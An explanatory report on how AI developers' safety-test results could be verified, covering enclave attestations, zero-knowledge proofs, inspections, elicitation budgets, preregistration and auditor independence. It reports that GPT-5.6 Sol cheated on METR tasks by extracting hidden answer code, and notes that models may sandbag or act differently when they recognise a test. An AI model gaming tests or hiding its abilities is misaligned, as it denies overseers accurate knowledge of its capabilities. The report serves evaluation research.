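Some processors can create a trusted execution environment, or enclave. This is a sealed area whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the machine's owner can't normally read or alter it. When the enclave starts, the chip takes a fingerprint of the software inside and signs it with a secret key designed never to leave the chip. The signed statement is called an attestation, and anyone can check its signature against the manufacturer's public key.

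Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to run safety tests inside an enclave. Imagine that a developer uses it to show that its model scores below the experts' 60% on 300 secret virology questions:

1. The evaluator agrees the questions and the marking program with a regulator, and publishes their fingerprint.
2. The developer publishes the fingerprint of its model.
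3. The enclave starts up, creates a new encryption key, and issues an attestation covering the key and its own software. Both sides check that they are dealing with a genuine enclave.
4. Each side encrypts its files for the enclave and sends them. Neither can read the other's.
5. The enclave computes the fingerprints of the files it received, runs the test and calculates a score of 41%.
6. It signs a statement containing the fingerprints and the score, and publishes the statement in a public log.

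Anyone can now check that the model with the first fingerprint scored 41% on the test with the second fingerprint. The developer could not have invented the figure, and nobody outside the enclave has seen the model and the questions together. Readers still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the regulator's opinion that the questions are hard enough.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud service. It ran a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to fit into the enclave's memory, on 500 prompts from each of three ordinary benchmarks. The enclave processed 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) per second, while a graphics processor (GPU) running an uncompressed version processed 202. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the GPU. At these rates, a test that used a million tokens would take more than six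 days and cost $58 in the enclave, compared with about 83 minutes and $1.20 on the GPU.

Much of the difference came from using ordinary processors instead of GPUs. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with built-in enclaves could cut the overhead to about five times. However, they noted in 2025 that these enclaves could not yet span several GPUs, which the largest models require.

### What the signed score leaves open

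The signature doesn't show that customers get the model that was tested. Schnabl and colleagues would solve this by also running the public service inside an enclave, which would sign each reply together with the model's fingerprint and test result. This is harder for dangerous-capability tests because evaluators often test a version with its safeguards off. If the developer removed the refusals through extra training, that version's fingerprint won't match the released model's, even if the developer is honest.

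The design offers a possible remedy, because an enclave can compress a model before the test and sign a statement that the compressed version came from the original. Schnabl and colleagues say this step could also cover extra training. A developer could then prove that the safeguards-off version came from the released model, but not that the training had left the model's abilities intact.

A developer may also have hidden other runs. If a dangerous model has a 20% chance of scoring below the threshold on any one run, a developer that secretly runs the test five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one low score to publish. The evaluator can prevent this by keeping control of the questions and recording every run in the public log before it starts. But the developer can still run similar tests on its own machines without reporting the results.

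Better elicitation might also have raised the score. In the Cambridge prototype, the compressed Llama model got 51.4% on a general knowledge test, but 57.4% after the researchers excluded answers that the marking program couldn't read. An enclave would have produced a valid signature for either figure. Confidentiality makes such faults harder to find, because an evaluator who receives only the final score can't see from the answers that the model used the wrong format or gave up early.

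Finally, the enclave may fail. Researchers have broken enclaves in several ways, including side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as how long a computation takes. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by well-resourced states. Developers often control the machines that run their models, so the party with a motive to break the enclave may also have physical access to it. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on hardware from several manufacturers, so that readers can rely on whichever they trust. This makes the score harder to fake but the secrets easier to steal, because a thief would need to break only one of the enclaves.

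### Proofs that don't depend on a chip

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. The developer writes the model's computation as a very long list of equations, such as "this number is the product of those two", and records every intermediate number. Software then turns this record into polynomials that satisfy a certain equation at every point if all the steps are right. If any step is wrong, the equation fails at almost every point, so testing it at one random point will almost certainly reveal the error.

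For example, two different polynomials of degree 1,000 can agree at no more than 1,000 points. If the checker picks one of 10³⁰ points at random, a false claim has at most a 1 in 10²⁷ chance of passing. Random numbers mask the weights, and the proof is tied to the model's fingerprint.

These proofs used to be practical only for tiny models. South and colleagues needed 2,781 seconds to prove a single token from a language model with 250,000 parameters, and the key for making the proof was 219 gigabytes. *zkLLM*, another system from 2024, handled models with up to 13 billion parameters. In a later comparison, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388 seconds on a 7-billion-parameter model.

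Two systems published in November 2026 are much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. Anthropic and its collaborators built FlashProve, a prototype for proving that a specific model generated a specific reply (Help Net Security, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026). They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token.

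| System | Parameters in the model | Time to make the proof | Time to check it | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues' system | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds for one token | 2.7 seconds | Yes |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds for one run | 2.4 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 19 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | 400 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches | 17 seconds | Yes |

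The systems ran on different hardware, so the times are only roughly comparable. Sable is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that a proof of this kind would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 uses. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

FlashProve needs about 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as an ordinary system to process the same text. That is probably too expensive for every customer's request, but a test involves much less text than a public service. At FlashProve's speed, a developer could prove the answers to 500 questions of 1,024 tokens each in about 78 minutes on one GPU, and an outsider could check all the proofs in under two and a half hours.

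This would work best for short multiple-choice tests. FlashProve can't handle more than 1,024 tokens at a time, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). A model that reasons at length before answering would exceed that limit, as would an AI agent that spends hours breaking into a practice network.

Anyone checking a FlashProve proof needs the question and the reply, which creates another difficulty when the questions are hazardous. South and colleagues describe a further proof that would hide both and reveal only the overall score. It would take more computing, and someone would have to audit the scoring program. They consider it much harder for tests in which the model writes code that the evaluator must run.

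### The model in the proof and the model in use

Both Sable and FlashProve prove the output of an integer version of a model, which rounds its numbers so that every run gives the same result. Companies normally run models with floating-point arithmetic, whose results can vary slightly between runs. Those differences can change a word in a reply, which can then change the rest of the reply. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that when researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with the integer model's preferred words, none matched at every position.

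The developer can run the danger test on the integer version. Solberg found that the integer versions of two models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard benchmarks. A gap that small would matter only for a model close to a threshold.

The mismatch is a bigger problem when outsiders want to check which model customers are using. South and colleagues propose that customers challenge the provider to prove individual replies. If the provider secretly used another model for 5% of replies, 60 random challenges would have a 95% chance of catching at least one of those replies. But an honest provider that serves the ordinary version might be unable to prove its replies and would then appear to be cheating. The challenges are fair only if the provider serves the integer version or the proof allows for small differences.

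*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) takes the second approach. It checks random pieces of the calculation that the company actually ran and accepts ordinary rounding errors. At its default setting, however, a company could skip just under half of the computation on every reply and still pass. Reducing that share to a tenth would make the proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. The main demonstration took 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, so the method is far from proven on the largest models.

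### How close the tools are to use

Developers could publish fingerprints of their models, tests and full reports today, but signed scores would take more work. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined documentation from May 2026 for the evaluation tools of Amazon's Bedrock, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI. All three could run a test and report the result, but none signed it cryptographically. An ordinary digital signature from the company would prove only that the company had issued the report, not that the score was real.

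Ansari expects companies could run models inside enclaves within two or three years, and he attributes the delay to their product decisions rather than to missing technology. Google sells enclaves to cloud customers but does not offer them for its Gemini service. He puts zero-knowledge proofs five to ten years away because he considers them far too slow for the most capable models.

He published that rating in September 2026. FlashProve, which came two months later, makes the rating look too pessimistic about speed, though it may still be right about adoption. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to use the system. Anthropic also cautions that the written protocol, the formally checked version and the software may not match exactly, so someone still has to compare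 them by hand.

### Inspectors who watch or repeat a test

People can check some things that these tools can't. Scher and Thiergart studied how countries could verify agreements about AI, including how to check whether a rival's model evaluations are authentic. They argue that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often replace technical methods that don't exist yet. An inspector on site could ask why a model had stopped early, request another attempt with a better tool, and read hazardous answers without taking a copy away.

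An inspector who only watches a test gets weak evidence, because a screen can show one model's name while another model runs. The inspector would also have to compute the fingerprint of the loaded file and compare it with the released model's. Even then, a developer could run the inspected tests honestly and rig the others.

After the developer has published its results, inspectors can choose a test and ask for a repeat. If the developer has committed to the model and the questions, it can't quietly replace either. Like outside evaluators, inspectors need to repeat only a sample of the tests to deter lying, provided a repeat reliably exposes a false score. Random variation between runs could explain a small discrepancy but not a large one.

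An inspection mainly convinces the inspector and whoever sent them. Everyone else has to trust the inspector's competence and independence. Two rival governments could each send their own inspectors, but customers and outside researchers can't. Staff interviews and whistleblower protections can also help, and Scher and Thiergart expect both to be effective for a wide range of claims. But they warn that the science of evaluation is still young, so an inspector may confirm that a test was authentic without learning whether the model is dangerous.

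### Full reports for officials and summaries for everyone else

A developer can also send the full report to a government body and publish a summary. Officials with the right clearance can then read the test questions, ask about missing tests and compare several companies. The public sees only the summary, so whether it should believe it depends on what the officials are prepared to state. If they confirm only that they received the report, the public learns almost nothing about whether the summary is accurate. It has much better reason to trust the summary if they state that they read the full results and that the summary leaves out no test that would change its conclusion, because the agency would be embarrassed if that statement proved false.

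A commitment can protect both sides in a later dispute. The developer can publish the full report's fingerprint alongside its summary. If the model causes harm two years later, a court can check that the report it receives is the one the developer originally wrote. This would strengthen California's duty to keep unredacted originals, because a developer could no longer swap in a more flattering version undetected.

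### Coordinated disclosure of dangerous capabilities

Secrecy can also protect people who need time to prepare. In cybersecurity, someone who finds a flaw in a program often tells its maker privately and waits for a repair before publishing. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a similar system for AI abilities that could be used for both attack and defence.

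Developers, government testers and independent researchers would report such abilities to a coordinator inside the US government. The coordinator would assess the reports and pass important ones to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to respond. In one of the proposal's hypothetical cases, a developer finds before release that its model is good at attacking computer systems. It works with the government to use that ability to protect critical infrastructure first. In another, improvements to a publicly available biological design tool make it better at designing pathogens, and the government uses the warnings to develop countermeasures.

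O'Brien and colleagues asked Congress to appoint the coordinator, strengthen reporting duties and pay for more government testing. They also wanted developers to set up a clear way for outside researchers to report discoveries. Many of the experts they interviewed thought existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Companies afraid of being punished for not reporting might send the coordinator too many trivial reports, while others might hold back reports they feared the law would not protect.

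The proposal relied partly on a federal reporting duty created by Executive Order 14110, which Ansari lists as revoked. Anthropic's Project Glasswing later gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, but Anthropic chose the partners itself.

Coordinated disclosure can make a warning credible to defenders, because they can test the model or the flaws it found before they act. The public has to wait for details or trust the defenders' account. Coordinated disclosure does much less to support a claim that a model is safe, because a developer that looked for flaws and found none has no more to send the coordinator than one that never looked.

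## Were the tests strong enough to find the danger?

A developer can report every score truthfully and still miss a danger that a better test would have found. Signing the scores or penalizing lies won't reveal the missed danger. Some researchers think improved testing can justify declaring a model safe, while others doubt that current tests can justify this for every kind of risk. They disagree mainly about what a model's failure on a test proves.

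### What ten failures show

Breaking into a practice network once is enough to show that a model can do it, but a failed attempt shows only that these testers, with these tools, didn't get it to succeed. The strength of a claim that a model lacks an ability therefore depends on how thoroughly the testers searched for it.

A model that succeeds at a task 26% of the time would still fail ten independent attempts in a row about 5% of the time. Ten straight failures therefore rule out only success rates above 26%, at 95% confidence. After 100 straight failures, that limit falls to 3%, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 failures. Low rates matter if an attacker can keep trying. At a 3% success rate, 100 attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success.

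Even this calculation covers only the method the testers used. It assumes that the attempts differ by chance alone, but if the testers forgot to give the model a necessary tool, 100 failures are the same mistake repeated 100 times. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, reports an extreme case in which GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on a test called SecEval. The test limited each reply to five tokens, but the service running the model rejected any limit below 16, so all 2,189 questions produced error messages. The marking program searched those messages for the letters A to D and occasionally matched the correct answer by accident. From this result, the usual statistical formula would have put the model's true score below 1%, but when the limit was raised to 16, the model scored 81.4%.

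### How much better elicitation changes a score

Most tests don't fail this badly, but a model's budget, tools and number of tries can still change its score a lot. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for Britain's AISI in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They let six models process far more text on each attempt than testers usually allow. They also had the models summarise their earlier work to continue past their memory limits, and let them submit new answers repeatedly. The table shows how much the average score rose between the typical budget and the larger one.

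| Test | Typical budget per attempt (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
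| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The mathematics result is rough because the test had only 12 problems and the gain had a spread of 11 points either way. Scores on the software tests rose little, partly because testers already use large budgets for them. But HealthBench scores also rose little, even though its starting budget was very small, so testers can't tell in advance whether a budget is large enough.

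McFadyen and colleagues also analysed AISI's results for ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks. All ten were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so their scores understate what they could achieve with a higher limit. Newer models tend to use a large token budget better, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. A limit that was high enough for an older model may therefore understate a newer model's ability by more.

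Feedback also helped. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised scores by 25.2 points when the models were told whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when they weren't. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether an attack has worked, so tests with feedback may be the better guide to cyber risk. That may be less true for work such as growing cells, where a mistake can take days to discover.

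Other cybersecurity studies have found different effects from larger budgets. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a test based on real software, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate rose from 11.0% to 19.2% when researchers raised the budget from $5 to $10 per task. More than half of the model's runs had ended early at the spending limit. But in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a much larger budget made almost no difference to one model's results on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that extra spending helped on Cybench, though unevenly. It also found that the most expensive runs on a test of defensive investigation were not always the best.

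A larger budget also can't make up for poor supporting software. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of a set of coding tasks with little elicitation and 62.2% with more. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar game-like environments with the organisation's standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved more of its earlier reasoning. The first run cost $26,000 and the second cost $19,000.

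*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, argues that a claim about a model's ability is only a claim about a testing configuration unless it includes the elicitation. The coding and game tests show how much elicitation can change results, but neither measures danger, so they don't show how many of developers' findings of no danger better elicitation would reverse.

### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

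Testers can also have trouble deciding what counts as a success. METR had this problem in June 2026 when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon of two hours means that a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

Sol cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same supporting software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

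| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the calculation | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

For example, suppose a model solves four of ten tasks honestly, cheats on four and fails two. It scores 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 67% if testers drop the tasks on which it cheated. The first method assumes that the model could not have solved any of those four tasks honestly, and the second assumes that it could have solved them all. Dropping the tasks avoids both assumptions but loses data. In Sol's case, METR had no results left for several of the long tasks it most needed.

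METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based these conclusions on the long-term trend in AI and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. An outside evaluation can therefore rest partly on the developer's evidence when the evaluator's main test is inconclusive.

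The cheating was evidence of ability, because a model that can find hidden answers has some skill at getting around technical barriers. A report that recorded those attempts only as failures would have omitted this evidence.

METR had good access. OpenAI provided the final model, a version without the usual restrictions, and Sol's raw reasoning, and answered questions about its internal evidence. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. The two sides informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone. OpenAI could still legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

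Fixing the cheating problem would not have removed all the uncertainty. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR needs some tasks a model can solve and some it can't, to place the model's ability between them. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so the tests could show that it was capable but not where its ability ended, and METR's estimate of 12 hours came with an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

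Models may also score below their ability or behave differently when they recognise a test, and OpenAI acknowledges that this limits what its alignment tests of Astra show.

### From test scores to laboratory work

High scores on written tests can also overstate danger. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post published by METR (2026) about the laboratory trial described below. But nobody knew how much a model like o3 would help a novice in a real laboratory.

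Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on harmless tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus.

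Only 4 of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 who used the internet without them (6.6%). The models seemed to help more with individual steps. For example, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though chance could explain that difference. When Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

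The trial doesn't rule out that the models gave useful help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people in either group finished the core tasks, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. It also measured what novices could get out of the models after four hours of training. Two in five never uploaded a picture for a model to analyse. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

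In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), researchers at SecureBio and the research institute RAND later studied the participants' conversations with the models. They examined a task that required participants to choose the right pieces of DNA before joining them together. The original study had counted 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right pieces. Only 12 of them (21%) finished the task, which suggested that poor hands-on skill was holding the rest back. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces, and the laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 people had used the right pieces and the right method in their final attempt. The 12 who succeeded make up 41% of those 29.

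Some of the failures came from the models' bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. A repeat of the trial could therefore find a larger effect. But their 41% is an upper estimate of how often hands-on work succeeded, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work.

Novices gained much more from AI when they worked entirely on computers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models often did even better on their own, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Both Hong's trial and Zhang's study compared novices with and without AI, but a developer that cited only Hong's would make its models look less helpful than one that cited only Zhang's.

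A gap between tests and practice also appears in AI research. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are self-contained and well specified, while most real work depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data published by OpenAI and Google to argue that models manage much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmark trend suggests. So a test may understate what a model could do with better elicitation and overstate what people can achieve with it, and a developer can't assume that these two errors cancel out.

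### Declaring the assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want developers to publish the assumptions that connect a low test score to a claim of safety. Three of these concern models that already exist:

- The developer has thought of every important way the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test would also fail at the dangerous task.
- The testers brought out the model's relevant abilities.

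STREAM's example of multiple-choice biology questions depends on the second assumption. If a model could help a novice in the laboratory without being able to answer such questions, a low score would prove little.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers could justify all three assumptions for misuse by people if they had enough expert knowledge and a version of the model without safety training. They don't see how developers could currently justify them for a model that acts on its own, because it might find a route to harm that no human had considered. Claims about future models need further assumptions, for example that warning signs will appear well before the danger does.

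They propose that outside experts review the justifications and that regulators halt development when the justifications are inadequate. A strict regulator might then have to stop work on any model with a serious risk of acting autonomously, so developers would probably resist the rule or write vague justifications. But declarations are useful even without such a rule. If a developer had to write "we assume that users will be no better at prompting than the novices in this trial", experts could dispute that assumption before release.

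### Registering tests and logging runs

A developer that has already seen its results can choose an interpretation to suit them. McCaslin and colleagues recommend advance registration, which would make this harder. Other sciences adopted the practice after many published findings failed to replicate. *Evaluation Cards* also asks whether testers registered a test's scope, methods and rules for choosing or excluding tasks before they built it.

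Hong's trial shows the benefit of registering the main measure in advance. The researchers chose completion of the core tasks before participants began, so readers know that 5.2% against 6.6% was the planned comparison and that the researchers calculated the 1.4-fold estimate afterwards. The team lowered the standard for one task after the trial ended, but it did so before learning which participants had used AI, and it disclosed the change.

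*EnvOS* (2026), which tests AI agents that operate computers, goes further by fixing the tasks, budgets, statistics and stopping rules before the first run and recording fingerprints of the files. The software will not run if the files change. The researchers could replace a run only for reasons registered in advance, such as a failure by the model's provider, and only a limited number of times.

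They also counted any run that used up its budget as a failure. That is reasonable in an ordinary test, but in a dangerous-capability test it would favour the developer, because the model might have been close to success. The developer should report such runs separately or extend them.

Registration could also commit testers to a poor method, because good elicitation often means noticing why a model failed and trying something else. A developer could avoid this by registering a minimum set of attempts and letting testers add more, provided that the extra attempts can raise the model's risk rating but never lower it.

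Even with a registered plan, a developer can repeat the test and publish only the lowest score. A public log of every run, like the one proposed for signed tests, would help. It should also record how each run ended. Such a log would have quickly shown that GPT-5.4's 0.3% came from error messages. METR could calculate three time horizons for Sol only because it had identified the cheating separately from ordinary failures. Someone also needs to compare the log with the company's computing records to catch any missing runs.

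### Budgets, repetition and safety margins

A minimum elicitation budget would stop developers from ending a test too soon. Stelling and colleagues assess whether a developer's elicitation matches the effort that likely attackers would make. They gave 75% on this criterion to a framework that promised to consider attackers' resources, but said it should specify them. The hypothetical attackers in STREAM's example had about $15,000, so a limit of $10 per task seems low.

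But a fixed sum will soon be out of date, so a rule could instead tell testers to keep raising the budget until more spending stops helping. McFadyen and colleagues treat growth in scores as weak when a tenfold increase in budget would add less than one percentage point at the current rate. By that standard, none of the ten models tested on the capture-the-flag tasks had levelled off. Testers need only one run with a large budget to draw the whole curve, because they can check which tasks the model had solved by each earlier point. But scores can also level off because the supporting software manages the model's memory badly, so a flat curve doesn't prove that testers have reached the limit of the model's ability.

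A second team might catch that kind of mistake if it has enough access to use its own methods. If each team would miss a dangerous ability 30% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss it 9% of the time. If they used the same tasks and software, both could miss it close to 30% of the time. Outside teams also have limited time. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* reports that METR spent two to three weeks of engineering time adapting its software to two models in its original time-horizon study, and did less for the others.

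Developers can allow for the remaining error with a safety margin. If the threshold is 60% and better elicitation typically adds 12 points, a developer should treat any score above 48% as a possible crossing. The margin would need to cover improvements users make after release, and it may have to grow if newer models gain more from large budgets. The margin would sometimes force developers to add safeguards to harmless models. It also can't make up for a broken test, since GPT-5.4's score on SecEval was wrong by 81 points.

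### What would show that a remedy works

Each remedy makes a prediction that researchers could check:

| Remedy | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|
| Declared assumptions | Experts who read the declarations can predict which all-clears will later prove wrong |
| Advance registration | Developers report more unfavourable results than they do for similar unregistered tests |
| Log of all runs | Auditors find no missing runs when they compare the log with computing records |
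| Minimum budget | Later testers rarely raise the score much, even with more money or new methods |
| Outside repetition | Second teams find dangerous abilities that the first team missed |
| Safety margin | Later improvements rarely take a cleared model past the threshold |

Comparing developers that register their tests with those that don't could mislead, because careful developers are more likely to register. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) offers a better design. Its researchers tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models, registered the full procedure on 25 March 2026, and then applied it to six models released later. They could not have chosen the configurations to suit the later models' results, because those models did not exist at the time of registration.

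Organisers could directly test a remedy, such as a minimum budget, by giving several teams models whose abilities are already known from long and expensive testing. They would randomly assign some teams to follow the remedy and count how often each group found the abilities. They should also include models without the abilities, to see whether the remedy produces more false alarms.

Researchers could also follow models after release and count how often someone found an ability that the developer had reported as absent, but they would need many models to learn much. If a developer cleared 20 models and nobody later found a dangerous ability in any of them, the true rate of wrong all-clears could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, and higher if nobody had looked hard.

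## Does it matter who chooses and pays the evaluator?

A second team can catch a developer's mistakes only if it has no reason to overlook them. Today the developer usually chooses that team and decides what it may see and whether to use it again. Developers argue that they need to make the choice themselves to find skilled, discreet evaluators. Critics reply that a company that chooses its own evaluators will end up with lenient ones, even without bribery.

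### Bias without a bribe

Letting a developer choose its evaluator can make all-clears less reliable even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose five honest evaluators differ only in how readily they call a model dangerous. The strictest misses 10% of dangerous models, and the others miss 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. An evaluator drawn at random would miss 30% on average, but a developer that has read their earlier reports can hire the most lenient one, which misses 50%. If 300 of 1,000 models were dangerous and the evaluators cleared all the safe ones, the share of all-clears that were wrong would rise from 11% to 18%.

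The hope of being hired again can also make an evaluator more lenient. Suppose an evaluator hopes for $2 million of future work from a developer, and a harsh report would cut its chance of getting that work from 90% to 60%. That would cost it $600,000 on average. It can avoid this loss without lying, by stopping its tests a few days early or describing a worrying result as inconclusive. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for evaluators' pay to be independent of their findings, but warns that this isn't enough if they think future work or access depends on a favourable report.

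An evaluator that takes no money still needs access to models. NPR reports that METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it a reason to keep a "cordial relationship with AI companies". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

Evaluators' personal financial ties also matter. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that many experts on advanced AI own shares in the companies they might assess. It proposes barring lead auditors from directly holding shares in a company they audit.

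### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest experimental evidence on these pressures comes from factories and dates from 2013. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The plants had to have their pollution audited, and they normally chose and paid the auditors themselves. The researchers left about half the plants under this system and changed four things for the rest:

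- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent agencies repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. They reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), when 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as legal. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings.

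Duflo and colleagues chose at random which plants came under the new rules, so they can credit the rules with the improvement. But they tested the changes largely as a package, so their main result doesn't show how much came from random assignment of auditors, central payment or repeat checks. A government that copied only the fixed fee might not get the same effect.

### What carries over to AI

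An AI developer has the same conflict of interest as a factory owner, since both gain from a result below a threshold and usually choose who measures it. Repeat checks might even work better for AI, because a saved copy of a model stays the same, while a factory's emissions change from day to day. A second team can therefore test exactly what the first team tested.

A second team checking an AI evaluation would find a disagreement harder to interpret than one checking pollution readings, because engineers have standard ways to measure particulates but evaluators have no agreed way to measure whether a model could help build a weapon. If the second team gets a higher score, the first may have been lenient, or it may have had a smaller budget or worse tools. A bonus for accuracy has the same problem, because somebody has to know the right answer. Organisers could instead reward evaluators for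 finding an ability that another team later confirms, but evaluators would then have no reason to avoid false alarms unless they were also penalised for unconfirmed findings.

Gujarat also had many more plants to compare, and enough auditors for random assignment to be meaningful. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on safety evaluations of advanced AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. If only two organisations can run a particular biology test, choosing one at random offers little protection.

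The Gujarat audits were compulsory, while most AI developers can refuse an evaluator. The auditors in Gujarat mainly filed false readings, but an AI evaluator may also honestly miss an ability, and paying it independently doesn't improve its methods. The trial is therefore strong evidence that letting companies choose and pay their own auditors can corrupt reports, but it can't show how often this happens in AI.

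### The evaluators' own standard

Evaluation organisations including METR, SecureBio and Transluce founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on common rules. Its first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. SecureBio, which helped write it, explains how it applies the standard:

- It asks for a version of the model without safeguards, and reports when its access was inadequate.
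- It discloses who funded the work and never accepts money that depends on the results.
- It chooses its own methods and controls its public report.
- It publishes enough about its methods and results for readers to interpret them.
- It withholds hazardous details and trade secrets, but doesn't let developers remove results because they are unfavourable.

The standard can't force a developer to cooperate. According to NPR, it says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio agreed to five days for GPT-6 Astra and narrowed its assessment to fit, but got only four. In the earlier example, 20 days of testing would uncover a hidden ability 88% of the time, but four days would do so only 34% of the time. SecureBio disclosed the shorter testing time, so readers can allow for it, but disclosing it didn't give SecureBio more time to test.

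On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for embedded evaluators, the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people. It calls for companies to use several independent organisations and give them access equivalent to highly privileged employees' access. The letter says evaluators should be able to speak directly to company boards and publish their findings after a limited, time-bound redaction process. It also calls for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues even if the findings are unflattering.

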